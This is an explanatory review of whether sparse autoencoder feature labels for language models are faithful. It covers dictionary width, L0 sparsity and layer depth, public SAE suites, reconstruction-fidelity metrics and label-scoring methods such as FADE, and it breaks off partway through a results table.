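# Does the faithfulness of sparse autoencoder feature explanations depend on dictionary width, sparsity or layer depth?

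## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its explanations claim

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. Each entry in the dictionary is called a *feature* and gets a short description, or *label*, usually written by another language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists a feature labeled "legal terms and court case references".

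A label can fit the text on which a feature is active and still misdescribe what the feature does to the model's output, so a labeled dictionary can be a less reliable guide to the model's internal state than it looks. Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how many features it has, how many of them are active at once and which layer of the model it is trained on. It is an open question how well those choices predict whether the labels are right.

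### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it holds a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The running vector is usually called the *residual stream*, a term that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

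Later layers receive the output of earlier ones only through the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the stream a bottleneck for this reason. A large error in the stream damages all later computation, more than a proportionally large error in one layer's contribution, which is only a small part of the total.

The individual numbers in the vector rarely mean anything on their own. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing each concept as a direction that overlaps with others. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. If this hypothesis is right, an SAE should recover the concepts, because it searches for a set of directions that can rebuild each activation from only a few of them.

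### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write $x$ for the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer, with $n$ entries. The SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder's output $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, one per feature, and $M$ is normally much larger than $n$. Most entries are zero. A positive entry $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction $d_j$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a constant plus the directions of the active features, each scaled by its activation. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

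Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where $S$ penalises activity and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error the SAE trades for a sparser code. Without some pressure towards sparsity the problem has no single answer, because with more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to write the same $x$ as a sum. Cunningham and colleagues take $S$ to be the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). Lieberum and colleagues take it to be the number of active features (an L0 penalty). An L1 penalty also falls when activations merely get smaller, so it pulls them below the values that would reconstruct $x$ best.

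SAEs differ most visibly in $\sigma$, the function that decides which entries stay above zero:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone, so the penalty has to do most of the work.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and zeroes the others, which makes a separate penalty unnecessary.
- BatchTopK applies the same rule across a batch of tokens, so the average is $K$ per token but a single token can use more or fewer.
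- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it.

These methods can be combined. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trains with TopK and then switches to a fixed threshold, so that $K$ becomes an average over the training text. On documents of about 8,000 tokens, eight times the training length, that average rose from 50 to 55.

### Width, L0 and layer

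*Width* is the number of features, $M$. The narrowest *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 features for 2,304 dimensions, or about seven per dimension. The widest have 1,048,576, or about 455 per dimension. Some papers report this ratio, called the expansion factor, instead of width. The two measures can rank SAEs differently. For example, a dictionary of 32,768 features has eight per dimension on Llama-3.1-8B but sixteen on Qwen3-1.7B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions.

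*L0* is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Most public SAEs have an L0 between about 10 and 150. An SAE with a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 50 uses, on average, 0.3% of its dictionary on each token. Researchers set L0 directly in a TopK SAE, but in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, L0 results from training. Joseph Bloom's *GPT2 Small SAEs*, better known as res-jb, use one L1 coefficient for all twelve layers, so L0 can differ between layers.

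The phrase "latent sparsity" causes trouble here ("latent" being another word for feature), because it can refer either to L0 or to the *firing rate* of a single feature, the share of tokens on which that feature is active. If $p_j$ is the firing rate of feature $j$, then

$$\text{L0} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j, \qquad \text{average firing rate} = \frac{\text{L0}}{M}$$

A wider dictionary with the same L0 has features that fire less often on average. In the SAEs of He and colleagues at $K = 50$, the average firing rate is 0.15% with 32,768 features and 0.04% with 131,072. He and colleagues also report that the whole distribution of firing rates shifts downwards in the wider dictionaries.

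L0 does not determine how often any particular feature fires. An L0 of 50 could come from ten features that fire on every token and thousands that together supply the other forty activations per token. He and colleagues aim for fewer than 2% of features to fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and accept about 10% that never fire in 100,000 tokens. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, train with two penalties, one that pulls L0 towards a target and another that acts only on individual features with high firing rates. Interpreting a finding about "sparse features" therefore requires checking whether the researchers varied L0 or the firing rates of individual features.

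The meaning of a *layer* number depends on the convention used. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues count from zero and read the residual stream after each block (a block is one full layer). For res-jb, the *6-RES-JB* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, gives the reading point as just before block 6, which would be layer 5 in *Gemma Scope*'s numbering. Layer 12 is nearly halfway through the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, while GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so relative depth makes more sense for comparisons across models.

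Researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer, so comparing two depths also means comparing two dictionaries. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* instead describes one SAE shared by all layers, in which some features are active at several depths.

### Three claims in one explanation

Someone who explains a model's output by saying that "the legal feature was active" is making three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

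One claim is that replacing the activation $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ while the model is running should hardly change the output. This is *substitution fidelity*, a property of the SAE as a whole.

Another claim is that the feature affects the output. To test this, a researcher can subtract $f_j d_j$ from the stream (*ablation*) or add a multiple $\alpha d_j$ to it (*steering*), then measure how much the next-token scores change. The size of this change is the feature's *causal effect*.

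The last is *label faithfulness*, which requires the change to be the one a reader would expect from the label. For example, removing a "legal" feature should make the model less likely to write about law.

The usual way of writing labels gives little direct support to this last claim. For example, He and colleagues send GPT-4o the 20 passages on which a feature is most active and ask for a description, so the resulting label summarizes inputs. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call such descriptions input-based and distinguish them from output-based ones, which list the words whose scores the feature's direction raises most.

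A feature's input and output sometimes fit together well. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires mostly on apostrophes, and ablating it most reduced the score of "s", the natural next token in a possessive or in "let's". But the same SAE had two more apostrophe features, for contexts such as "we'll" and "don't". "Apostrophes" fairly summarizes the inputs to any of the three, but would be a poor guide to which letters each one promotes.

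### An invented example

In a toy model whose residual stream $x$ has two dimensions, later layers use the first coordinate to raise the score of French words and the second to raise the score of a comma. Neither coordinate affects the scores of legal words. The training text contains French recipes, where $x = (5, 0)$; English shopping lists, where $x = (0, 5)$; and French court rulings, whose long sentences contain many commas, where $x = (6, 8)$.

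The SAE has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. It uses TopK with $K = 1$, the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction, and the biases are zero.

| Text | $x$ | Dot products | Active feature | $\hat{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 3 | (1, 0), at 5 | (5, 0) |
| English shopping list | (0, 5) | 0, 5, 4 | (0, 1), at 5 | (0, 5) |
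| French court ruling | (6, 8) | 6, 8, 10 | (0.6, 0.8), at 10 | (6, 8) |

The reconstruction is always exact, so replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ changes nothing and substitution fidelity is perfect. The feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ fires only on court rulings. A labelling model shown the feature's top passages would reasonably write "legal language", and that label would perfectly predict where the feature fires.

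Ablating the feature on a ruling reduces the vector to $(0, 0)$, which lowers the score for French words by 6 and the score for a comma by 8. The causal effect is large, but the scores of legal terms do not change. Steering with the feature on a shopping list would produce French and commas, not legal terms. The label is wrong about the model's behaviour, and neither the reconstruction error nor the match between label and activations shows this.

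A narrower, less sparse SAE would do better here. With only the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $K = 2$, its reconstruction is still exact, and it represents a ruling as French plus commas, which is how the model treats it. In the wider SAE, the French feature stays at zero on rulings because a more specific feature replaces it, a pattern known as feature absorption. The toy case shows that two SAEs with identical reconstructions can support different explanations, one of them false, but it doesn't show how often absorption happens in real models.

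A feature can also be needed for reconstruction without having a causal effect on the output. If later layers did not use the second coordinate, an exact reconstruction of the shopping lists would still require the comma feature, but ablating it would not change the output.

### The public SAE suites

Most of the evidence on real models comes from a few published suites, each a set of SAEs trained with the same recipe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is the newest of the suites below. The table covers only residual-stream SAEs, and K stands for 1,024 features.

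| Suite | Models | Layers | Widths | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| res-jb | GPT-2 Small | All 12 | 24K | Set indirectly, by an L1 penalty |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | All in 2B and 9B; three in 27B | 16K and 64K (2B), 16K and 128K (9B) at all layers; up to 1M at a few; 128K (27B) | Several values for each width and layer |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All | 16K and 256K at all layers; also 64K and 1M at four | Targets of 10 and 100 at all layers; 10, 50 and 150 at four |
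| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | 32K and 128K | About 50 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 32K to 128K, depending on the model | 50 or 100 |

The suites differ in how well they separate the effects of width, sparsity and depth. Res-jb has one width and one sparsity penalty, so it only allows comparisons between layers. *Llama Scope* has two widths at the same L0, which allows a clean comparison of width at every depth. In *Qwen-Scope*, the five dense models have one width each, always sixteen times the dimension of the residual stream. Its two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on any token, have two widths, but the 32K dictionaries have an L0 of 50 and the 128K ones have an L0 of 100, so a difference between them could come from either setting. *Gemma Scope* has seven widths at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20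 of the 9B model. *Gemma Scope 2* comes closest to a full grid, with four widths and three L0 targets at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

These are all open models, far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026. He and colleagues list larger SAEs for proprietary models, with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4. The weights of both models are private, so outside researchers cannot run them with an activation swapped or a feature removed. The published tests therefore use open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, often far fewer, and their results may not carry over to frontier models.

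## Testing whether the reconstruction can stand in for the activation

Substitution fidelity is the easiest of the three claims to test, because the test needs no labels and no choice of feature. A researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the language model on text that the SAE did not see in training, and record the next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run it again on the same text, pausing at the layer on which the SAE was trained.
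3. Pass each token's activation $x$ through the SAE and put the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in its place.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Compare the two sets of next-token probabilities.

The test is demanding because the residual stream is a bottleneck, so step 3 replaces everything the model has computed up to that point.

### Four measures

*Variance explained* needs no comparison of outputs. It measures how close the reconstructions are to the activations, relative to how much the activations vary around their mean $\mu$. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a change to how SAEs learn, gives the usual formula:

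$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0.

The other measures compare outputs. *Cross-entropy*, or loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The *rise in cross-entropy* is $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, where $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place and $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model.

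*KL divergence* takes every possible next token into account. With $P$ for the original probabilities and $Q$ for the probabilities after the swap, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

averaged over positions. It is zero only if the swap changes nothing.

*Loss recovered* places the rise in cross-entropy on a scale that runs from a ruined model to an intact one. The formula in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, is

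$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_0$ is the loss when the researcher sets the activation to zero.

### Reading a score of 98.8%

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives these figures for one *Gemma Scope* SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE has 16,384 features and an L0 of about 80. The last row is perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

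| | Original activation | SAE reconstruction | Activation set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.94 | 3.05 | 12.44 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 0.10 | 10.06 |
| Perplexity | 18.9 | 21.1 | about 250,000 |

The loss recovered is $(3.05 - 12.44)/(2.94 - 12.44) = 9.39/9.50$, or 98.8%.

This score sounds nearly perfect, mainly because the baseline is so poor. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 250,000 means that the model with a zeroed residual stream is guessing almost at random, and nearly any reconstruction does well by comparison. An SAE that raised the loss by twice as much, 0.22, would still score 97.7%. An SAE that scored 90% would severely damage the model, giving a loss of 3.89 and a perplexity of 49.

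The rise of 0.11 is more informative on its own, because it means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 10%. Whether that is a lot depends on how much training compute it takes to lower the loss by the same amount, which can be a great deal for large models. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on SAEs for specialised domains, cites Gao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4, with an SAE of 16 million features inserted, had the loss of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

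Without such a conversion, it is hard to say what counts as a good result. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that KL divergence and cross-entropy work well for ranking SAEs against each other but give no absolute measure of faithfulness.

The same Gemma SAE looks much worse when measured by variance explained, which is 0.75. Its reconstructions miss a quarter of the variance, even though they raise the loss by only 0.11. The missing quarter could be mostly unimportant, or 0.11 could be the usual increase in loss for an error of that size.

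### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared SAE reconstruction errors with random errors of the same size, using the res-jb SAEs for GPT-2 Small. For each token, he measured the distance $\varepsilon = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert$ between the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the original activation $x$, then picked a random point at the same distance from $x$. He ran the later layers from each of these two points and compared the outputs with the original output. He did this for every layer, one at a time, on 2 million tokens.

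The SAE errors produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random errors, depending on the layer, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few extreme tokens do not account for the gap.

Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations:

- **Shrinkage.** An L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short. But shortening the true activation to the length of the reconstruction left the output almost unchanged, and stretching the reconstruction to the correct length made the KL divergence slightly worse. The damage comes from the error's direction.
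- **Errors that add up across tokens.** SAE errors on neighbouring tokens may push the same way, while random errors cancel. But when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, the SAE error still did more than twice the damage at that token. The same held at the following token, except in layer 11.
- **Rare tokens.** Token frequency had no correlation with the size of the gap.

Results for individual tokens are more mixed. Gurnee compared single reconstructions at layer 6 with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more.

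He also replaced the outputs of attention layers, a much smaller swap, and there the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee prefers KL divergence to loss because loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If the reconstruction changes the other tokens' probabilities but not that one, the loss stays the same. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post was unsure that an SAE should preserve the whole distribution, because small differences among wrong tokens may be noise that needs no explanation. The choice of metric matters less for averages, since the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence if the text were sampled from the model's own probabilities. For the Gemma SAE above, the two are 0.11 and 0.10.

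### Replies to the experiment

One commenter thought the gap could be mild evidence in favour of SAEs. The argument assumes that later layers read the activation along particular directions and filter out small readings as noise. A random error in a space of 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to all of these directions, so it changes each reading only slightly. An SAE error is concentrated on a few feature directions, and if the model reads those directions, the error can push some readings past the noise threshold and change the computation. Gurnee thought the basic argument was sensible, but replied that it predicts unusually high damage for every SAE reconstruction, and his single-token results varied too much to fit that prediction.

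Another commenter suggested that the SAE leaves some features out entirely, and Gurnee agreed that something like this was probably happening. Information present on every token is especially hard to represent in a sparse code. Gurnee notes that the position embeddings of GPT-2 Small have a rank of about 20, so recording a token's position exactly would take about 20 active features for position alone.

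The most important reply was that random errors are an unfair baseline, which Gurnee had listed as a possibility himself. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500 of them, and the model mostly ignores the rest. About half of a random error's squared length is then in dimensions that hardly matter, while an SAE error is mostly in the 500 dimensions where activations vary.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with more realistic errors. They drew two random vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and used the difference between them as the error's direction. In another version, they used the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. They avoided directions that start from the activation under test, because moving from $x$ towards another activation also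 subtracts part of $x$, which is damaging in itself.

These baselines removed most of the gap. At layer 6, SAE errors and realistic random errors had nearly the same KL divergence across SAEs with a range of L0 values. The two matched less closely at some other layers, which Lee and Heimersheim do not explain.

"Pathological" therefore looks too strong, but the corrected result is not very favourable to SAEs. If an SAE kept the information the model uses and discarded the rest, its errors should be less harmful than random errors made of ordinary variation. At layer 6, the two kinds of error were about equally harmful.

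### What the errors contain

SAE errors are systematic rather than pure noise, since the activation partly predicts them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of $x$ predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm.

Engels and colleagues treat the predictable and unpredictable parts of the SAE's error separately, since they may have different causes. The predictable part seems to contain more features that the SAE has not yet learned, and SAEs trained on the unpredictable part perform worse. They propose that some of the error comes from the SAE itself, not from the model's representation. The unpredictable part still causes a proportional share of the rise in loss.

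Because reconstruction errors affect the output, researchers who trace a computation through SAE features often keep the errors in the model. They write $x = \hat{x} + e$ and leave the error $e$ in the stream as an extra term, called an error node. This leaves the model's output unchanged, however poor the SAE is. But $e$ has no label, so if the behaviour under study depends heavily on it, a diagram of labeled features can look complete while explaining only part of the behaviour.

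### How variance explained can rise while behaviour gets worse

Suppose the residual stream has one direction with a variance of 100, which later layers don't use, and another with a variance of 1, which determines the output. An SAE that reconstructs the important direction exactly and the unused one with a mean squared error of 4 explains $1 - 4/101$, or 96.0%, of the variance. Another SAE that reconstructs the unused direction exactly but drops the important one explains 99.0% of the variance, even though it ruins the output.

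A small reconstruction error $\delta$ changes the model's loss by about $g^\top \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Variance explained gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. These may not be the directions the loss is most sensitive to, and the usual autoencoder training objective has no term that makes them the same.

Real models have directions with enormous variance. Many models produce *massive activations*, very large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, which are connected to a habit of directing spare attention to those tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that a single direction carries 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, and $U$ is the share of variance an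 SAE leaves unexplained, then

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\, U_{\text{top}} + (1 - w)\, U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the top direction almost exactly, so $U_{\text{top}}$ is close to zero and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is about $U_{\text{total}}/(1 - w)$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside the top direction unexplained. That unexplained fraction is about 890 times the unexplained fraction of the total variance.

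This error affects the model's performance. Delisle and Tan removed the top direction before training an SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active features, these SAEs degraded the model's performance up to 44% less than standard SAEs. They also trained SAEs on Qwen activations rescaled so that no direction dominates. Compared with a standard SAE, the error outside the top direction was 39.4% lower, but total error was 2.4 times as high. Selecting by variance explained would therefore have favored the standard SAE, even though it captured less of the activation outside the top direction.

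The problem affects some public suites much more than others. Delisle and Tan divided $U_{\text{rest}}$ by $U_{\text{total}}$ for each SAE they checked. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope*, so the problem barely affects their variance figures. It was 2.1 for *Gemma Scope 2* and 98.8 for *Qwen-Scope*. Removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme norms lowered the *Qwen-Scope* ratio to about 1.03. The Qwen Team had excluded such activations from training. Differences in variance explained between suites can therefore reflect how each team treated a small fraction of tokens.

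*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a blog post from February 2026, compares TopK SAEs in the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M and finds higher variance explained alongside a larger increase in loss. At $K = 8$, variance explained was 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger one, but inserting the SAE raised the loss by 66% in the smaller model and 76% in the larger. The larger model's activations had about 18 times the variance, so its reconstruction error was a smaller share of the variance despite being almost four times as large. The pattern was the same at all six values of $K$.

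This is a small, informal study, and its result may not hold. It used one training run per setting and only 10 million tokens per SAE, and the confidence intervals for the loss overlap at $K = 8$. When the SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens at $K = 32$, the order reversed, and the loss rose by 10% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger. Insufficient training therefore explains at least part of the original pattern.

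The closest reviewed evidence concerns a different comparison. In a NeurIPS workshop paper, Lee and Heimersheim note that SAEs trained to preserve the model's output tend to have large reconstruction errors but low KL divergence. This supports the general point that a large reconstruction error doesn't always mean a high KL divergence, but it doesn't support the blog post's claim about larger models.

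### What a good score leaves open

In the toy model, the "legal language" label was false even though substitution fidelity was perfect. The test doesn't use labels, so shuffling all the labels in a dictionary would leave all four measures unchanged.

The test is just as uninformative about any one feature, because it depends only on the sum of all the active ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as SAEs trained on 500 million. According to the paper, however, an SAE that matches the behaviour of one trained on more data has not necessarily learned the same features.

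Delisle and Tan found an even sharper mismatch in GPT-2, where their SAEs explained 99.6% of the variance. They ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE that differed only in its random seed, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. An SAE can build the dominant direction from many different sets of features, so a feature can seem crucial in one training run even if it has no counterpart in another.

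An SAE can even reconstruct better with the wrong features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model whose true features are known. When an SAE had to use fewer active features than the toy model had, it mixed several true features together and achieved a lower reconstruction error than a dictionary of the true features.

The scores are also averages over ordinary text, which can hide a failure on a particular task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two SAEs with equal reconstruction error and equal L0 can preserve different information. Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with an extra term that protects whatever a linear classifier could read from the activations. On ordinary text, the average KL divergence of these SAEs was no worse than that of standard SAEs, within a preset margin, but they did worse on a test of whether the model picks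 the right name to complete a sentence about two people.

Finally, Kumar and Ahuja, who work on image models, object to tests that rebuild an activation and pass it back to the original network, because the network then does the difficult part, computing the output from the features. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 13 more layers do this. A high score means that those layers can still reach roughly the right prediction from the reconstruction, but a person with only the list of active features and their labels might not be able to.

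## Testing whether a feature does what its label says

A person who sees only a list of active features has to trust their labels, and most labels come from one kind of procedure. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a framework for scoring labels, describe their own version:

1. Run the language model over a large body of text and record where the feature fires. They used about 89 million sentences.
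2. Keep the 1,000 sentences with the highest activations, roughly the top 0.001%.
3. Draw about 15 of these at random and mark the words on which the feature fired, with a heavier mark for a stronger activation.
4. Ask another language model what the marked words have in common. It may also answer that there is no common concept.

The labelling model never receives the first model's subsequent predictions, so its label can describe the inputs accurately but give little information about the feature's effects, which depend on the later layers. Ablating feature $j$ always changes the residual stream along the same direction, by $-f_j d_j$. But Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that the remaining layers can turn this change into different changes in the output, depending on the rest of the text.

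Labels can also come from the feature's direction. The simplest way is to multiply $d_j$ by the unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into token scores, and use the ten highest-scoring tokens as the label. This ignores how the layers in between would change the direction. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead insert the direction into a language model and fine-tune the later layers to describe it in words. They report that the method works on features absent from its training data and on separately trained dictionaries.

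### Predicting where the feature fires

In the oldest automated test, from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), a language model uses the label to guess the activation on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Puri and colleagues object that this test uses a lot of compute and favours broad labels. They checked the test on published labels for neurons (the model's own units, not SAE features) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the highest correlation scores did only slightly better than average on two of FADE's measures and worse than average on a third.

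Another test has a language model write new texts that fit the label, then checks whether the feature fires on them. A label that merely resembles the feature's top-activating passages often fails this test. One feature in *FADE* was labeled "belt" but responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", and sentences about belts did not activate it strongly. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) studies how reliably a feature fires when it should.

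FADE has three scores for the match between label and activations:

- **Clarity** compares the texts written from the label with ordinary sentences. If $a_c$ is the activation on a random written text and $a_n$ the activation on a random ordinary sentence, clarity is $|2P(a_c > a_n) - 1|$. It is 1 if the two groups separate completely and 0 if they overlap completely.
- **Responsiveness** uses the same formula on real sentences. A judge, normally GPT-4o mini, rates 500 of them for whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. Fifty come from the feature's strongest activations and the rest from lower ranges. FADE drops the "partly present" cases and compares the other two groups.
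- **Purity** ranks those rated sentences by activation and measures how well the concept fills the top of the ranking. At each sentence that contains the concept, it takes the share of sentences so far that contain it, then averages these shares. If only three sentences contain the concept and they rank first, second and fourth, purity is $(1 + 1 + 0.75)/3$, or 0.92.

A feature that fires on "each" and on many unrelated words has low purity under the label "the word *each*", even if it fires every time the word appears. The toy model's "legal language" feature would score perfectly on all three measures, since it fires on every court ruling and on nothing else.

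### Removing the feature

Ablation tests whether the model uses the feature. Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x} - f_j d_j$ removes the feature but also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error. To control for this error, a researcher can compare the result with a run on $\hat{x}$, so that both runs contain the error, or subtract $f_j d_j$ from the original $x$, so that neither run does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, adds that even the second method may produce an activation unlike any the model produces on its own. An effect measured with either control is therefore evidence about the edit, and explaining the unedited computation requires further evidence.

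Features can correlate strongly with a behaviour but have almost no effect on it. Chen (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whose activation differed between right and wrong answers. Suppressing most of the features linked to wrong answers but not to uncertainty barely changed accuracy, while suppressing features linked only to uncertainty severely reduced it. A label such as "the answer is wrong" could therefore predict a feature's activation quite well without identifying a cause of the error. Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, because a feature could change the wording of an answer without changing whether it is right.

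*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for truth. It used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from the model's activations. The features whose directions best matched the probe's weights were often not the ones that most affected the model's answer, and ablating features that mattered only to the probe mostly changed the probe's output. Using the features' activations as well as their directions identified substantially more of the features that affected behaviour. The evidence comes from a single true/false task.

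The size of an ablation effect also doesn't show whether the label is right. In the toy model, removing the "legal language" feature had a large effect, but on French words and commas. Size can even be a poor guide to which features are important, since most of the top-ranked features in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs had no match in a second training run. Removing the dominant direction before training raised the share of the top 50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% across the models with massive activations.

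### Steering the model and judging the text

FADE's fourth score, *faithfulness*, directly tests the label against the model's output. Puri and colleagues let the model continue each of 50 random texts for 30 tokens while they hold the feature at a chosen strength. They use seven strengths: $-50$, $-10$, $-1$, 0, 1, 10 and 50 times the feature's highest observed activation. The judge then rates how strongly each continuation expresses the concept in the label.

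Let $R$ be the list of shares of continuations that contain the concept, one for each strength, and $R_0$ the share when the feature is at zero. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max R - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

with negative values set to zero. The denominator is the largest increase possible. If a feature labeled "legal language" raises the share of legal continuations from 5% to 30% at its best strength, it scores $(0.30 - 0.05)/(1 - 0.05) = 0.26$. In other words, steering closed about a quarter of the gap between the starting rate and a model that writes about law every time.

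Taking the maximum across strengths makes the score lenient. A feature that produces legal text at its normal peak activation gets the same score as one that does so only at 50 times that peak, which the model never reaches in ordinary use. The maximum can also come from a negative strength, which pushes the activation away from the feature's direction. That would suggest the label describes the opposite of the feature's effect.

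Chance also raises the maximum. Suppose a feature has no effect and the concept appears at random in 5% of continuations. With seven independent batches of 50, the expected score is about 0.05, because the formula uses the batch in which the concept happens to appear most often. The bias is smaller for rarer concepts, and it was probably small in practice, since neurons in Gemma-2-2B scored only about 0.01 on average.

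The score also measures suppression poorly, because it counts only increases above $R_0$. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this. The problem would be hard to fix with random texts, because if only 1% of continuations mention law to begin with, a feature that prevents legal text has almost nothing to remove.

The judge also makes errors. When GPT-4o rated a concept as clearly present in a sentence, GPT-4o mini agreed 79% of the time. If the judge misses a fifth of the legal continuations in the example, the two rates become 4% and 24%, and the score falls from 0.26 to 0.21. The judge could also count too many continuations as legal, because FADE does not check that steered text is still grammatical or meaningful. For example, the judge could accept the word "court" repeated thirty times as legal language.

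Puri and colleagues compared several kinds of label for *Gemma Scope* features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using 1,000 randomly chosen features:

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, from top-activating texts | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Top-activating texts, with a revised prompt and cleaner data | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
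| The ten words the direction most promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

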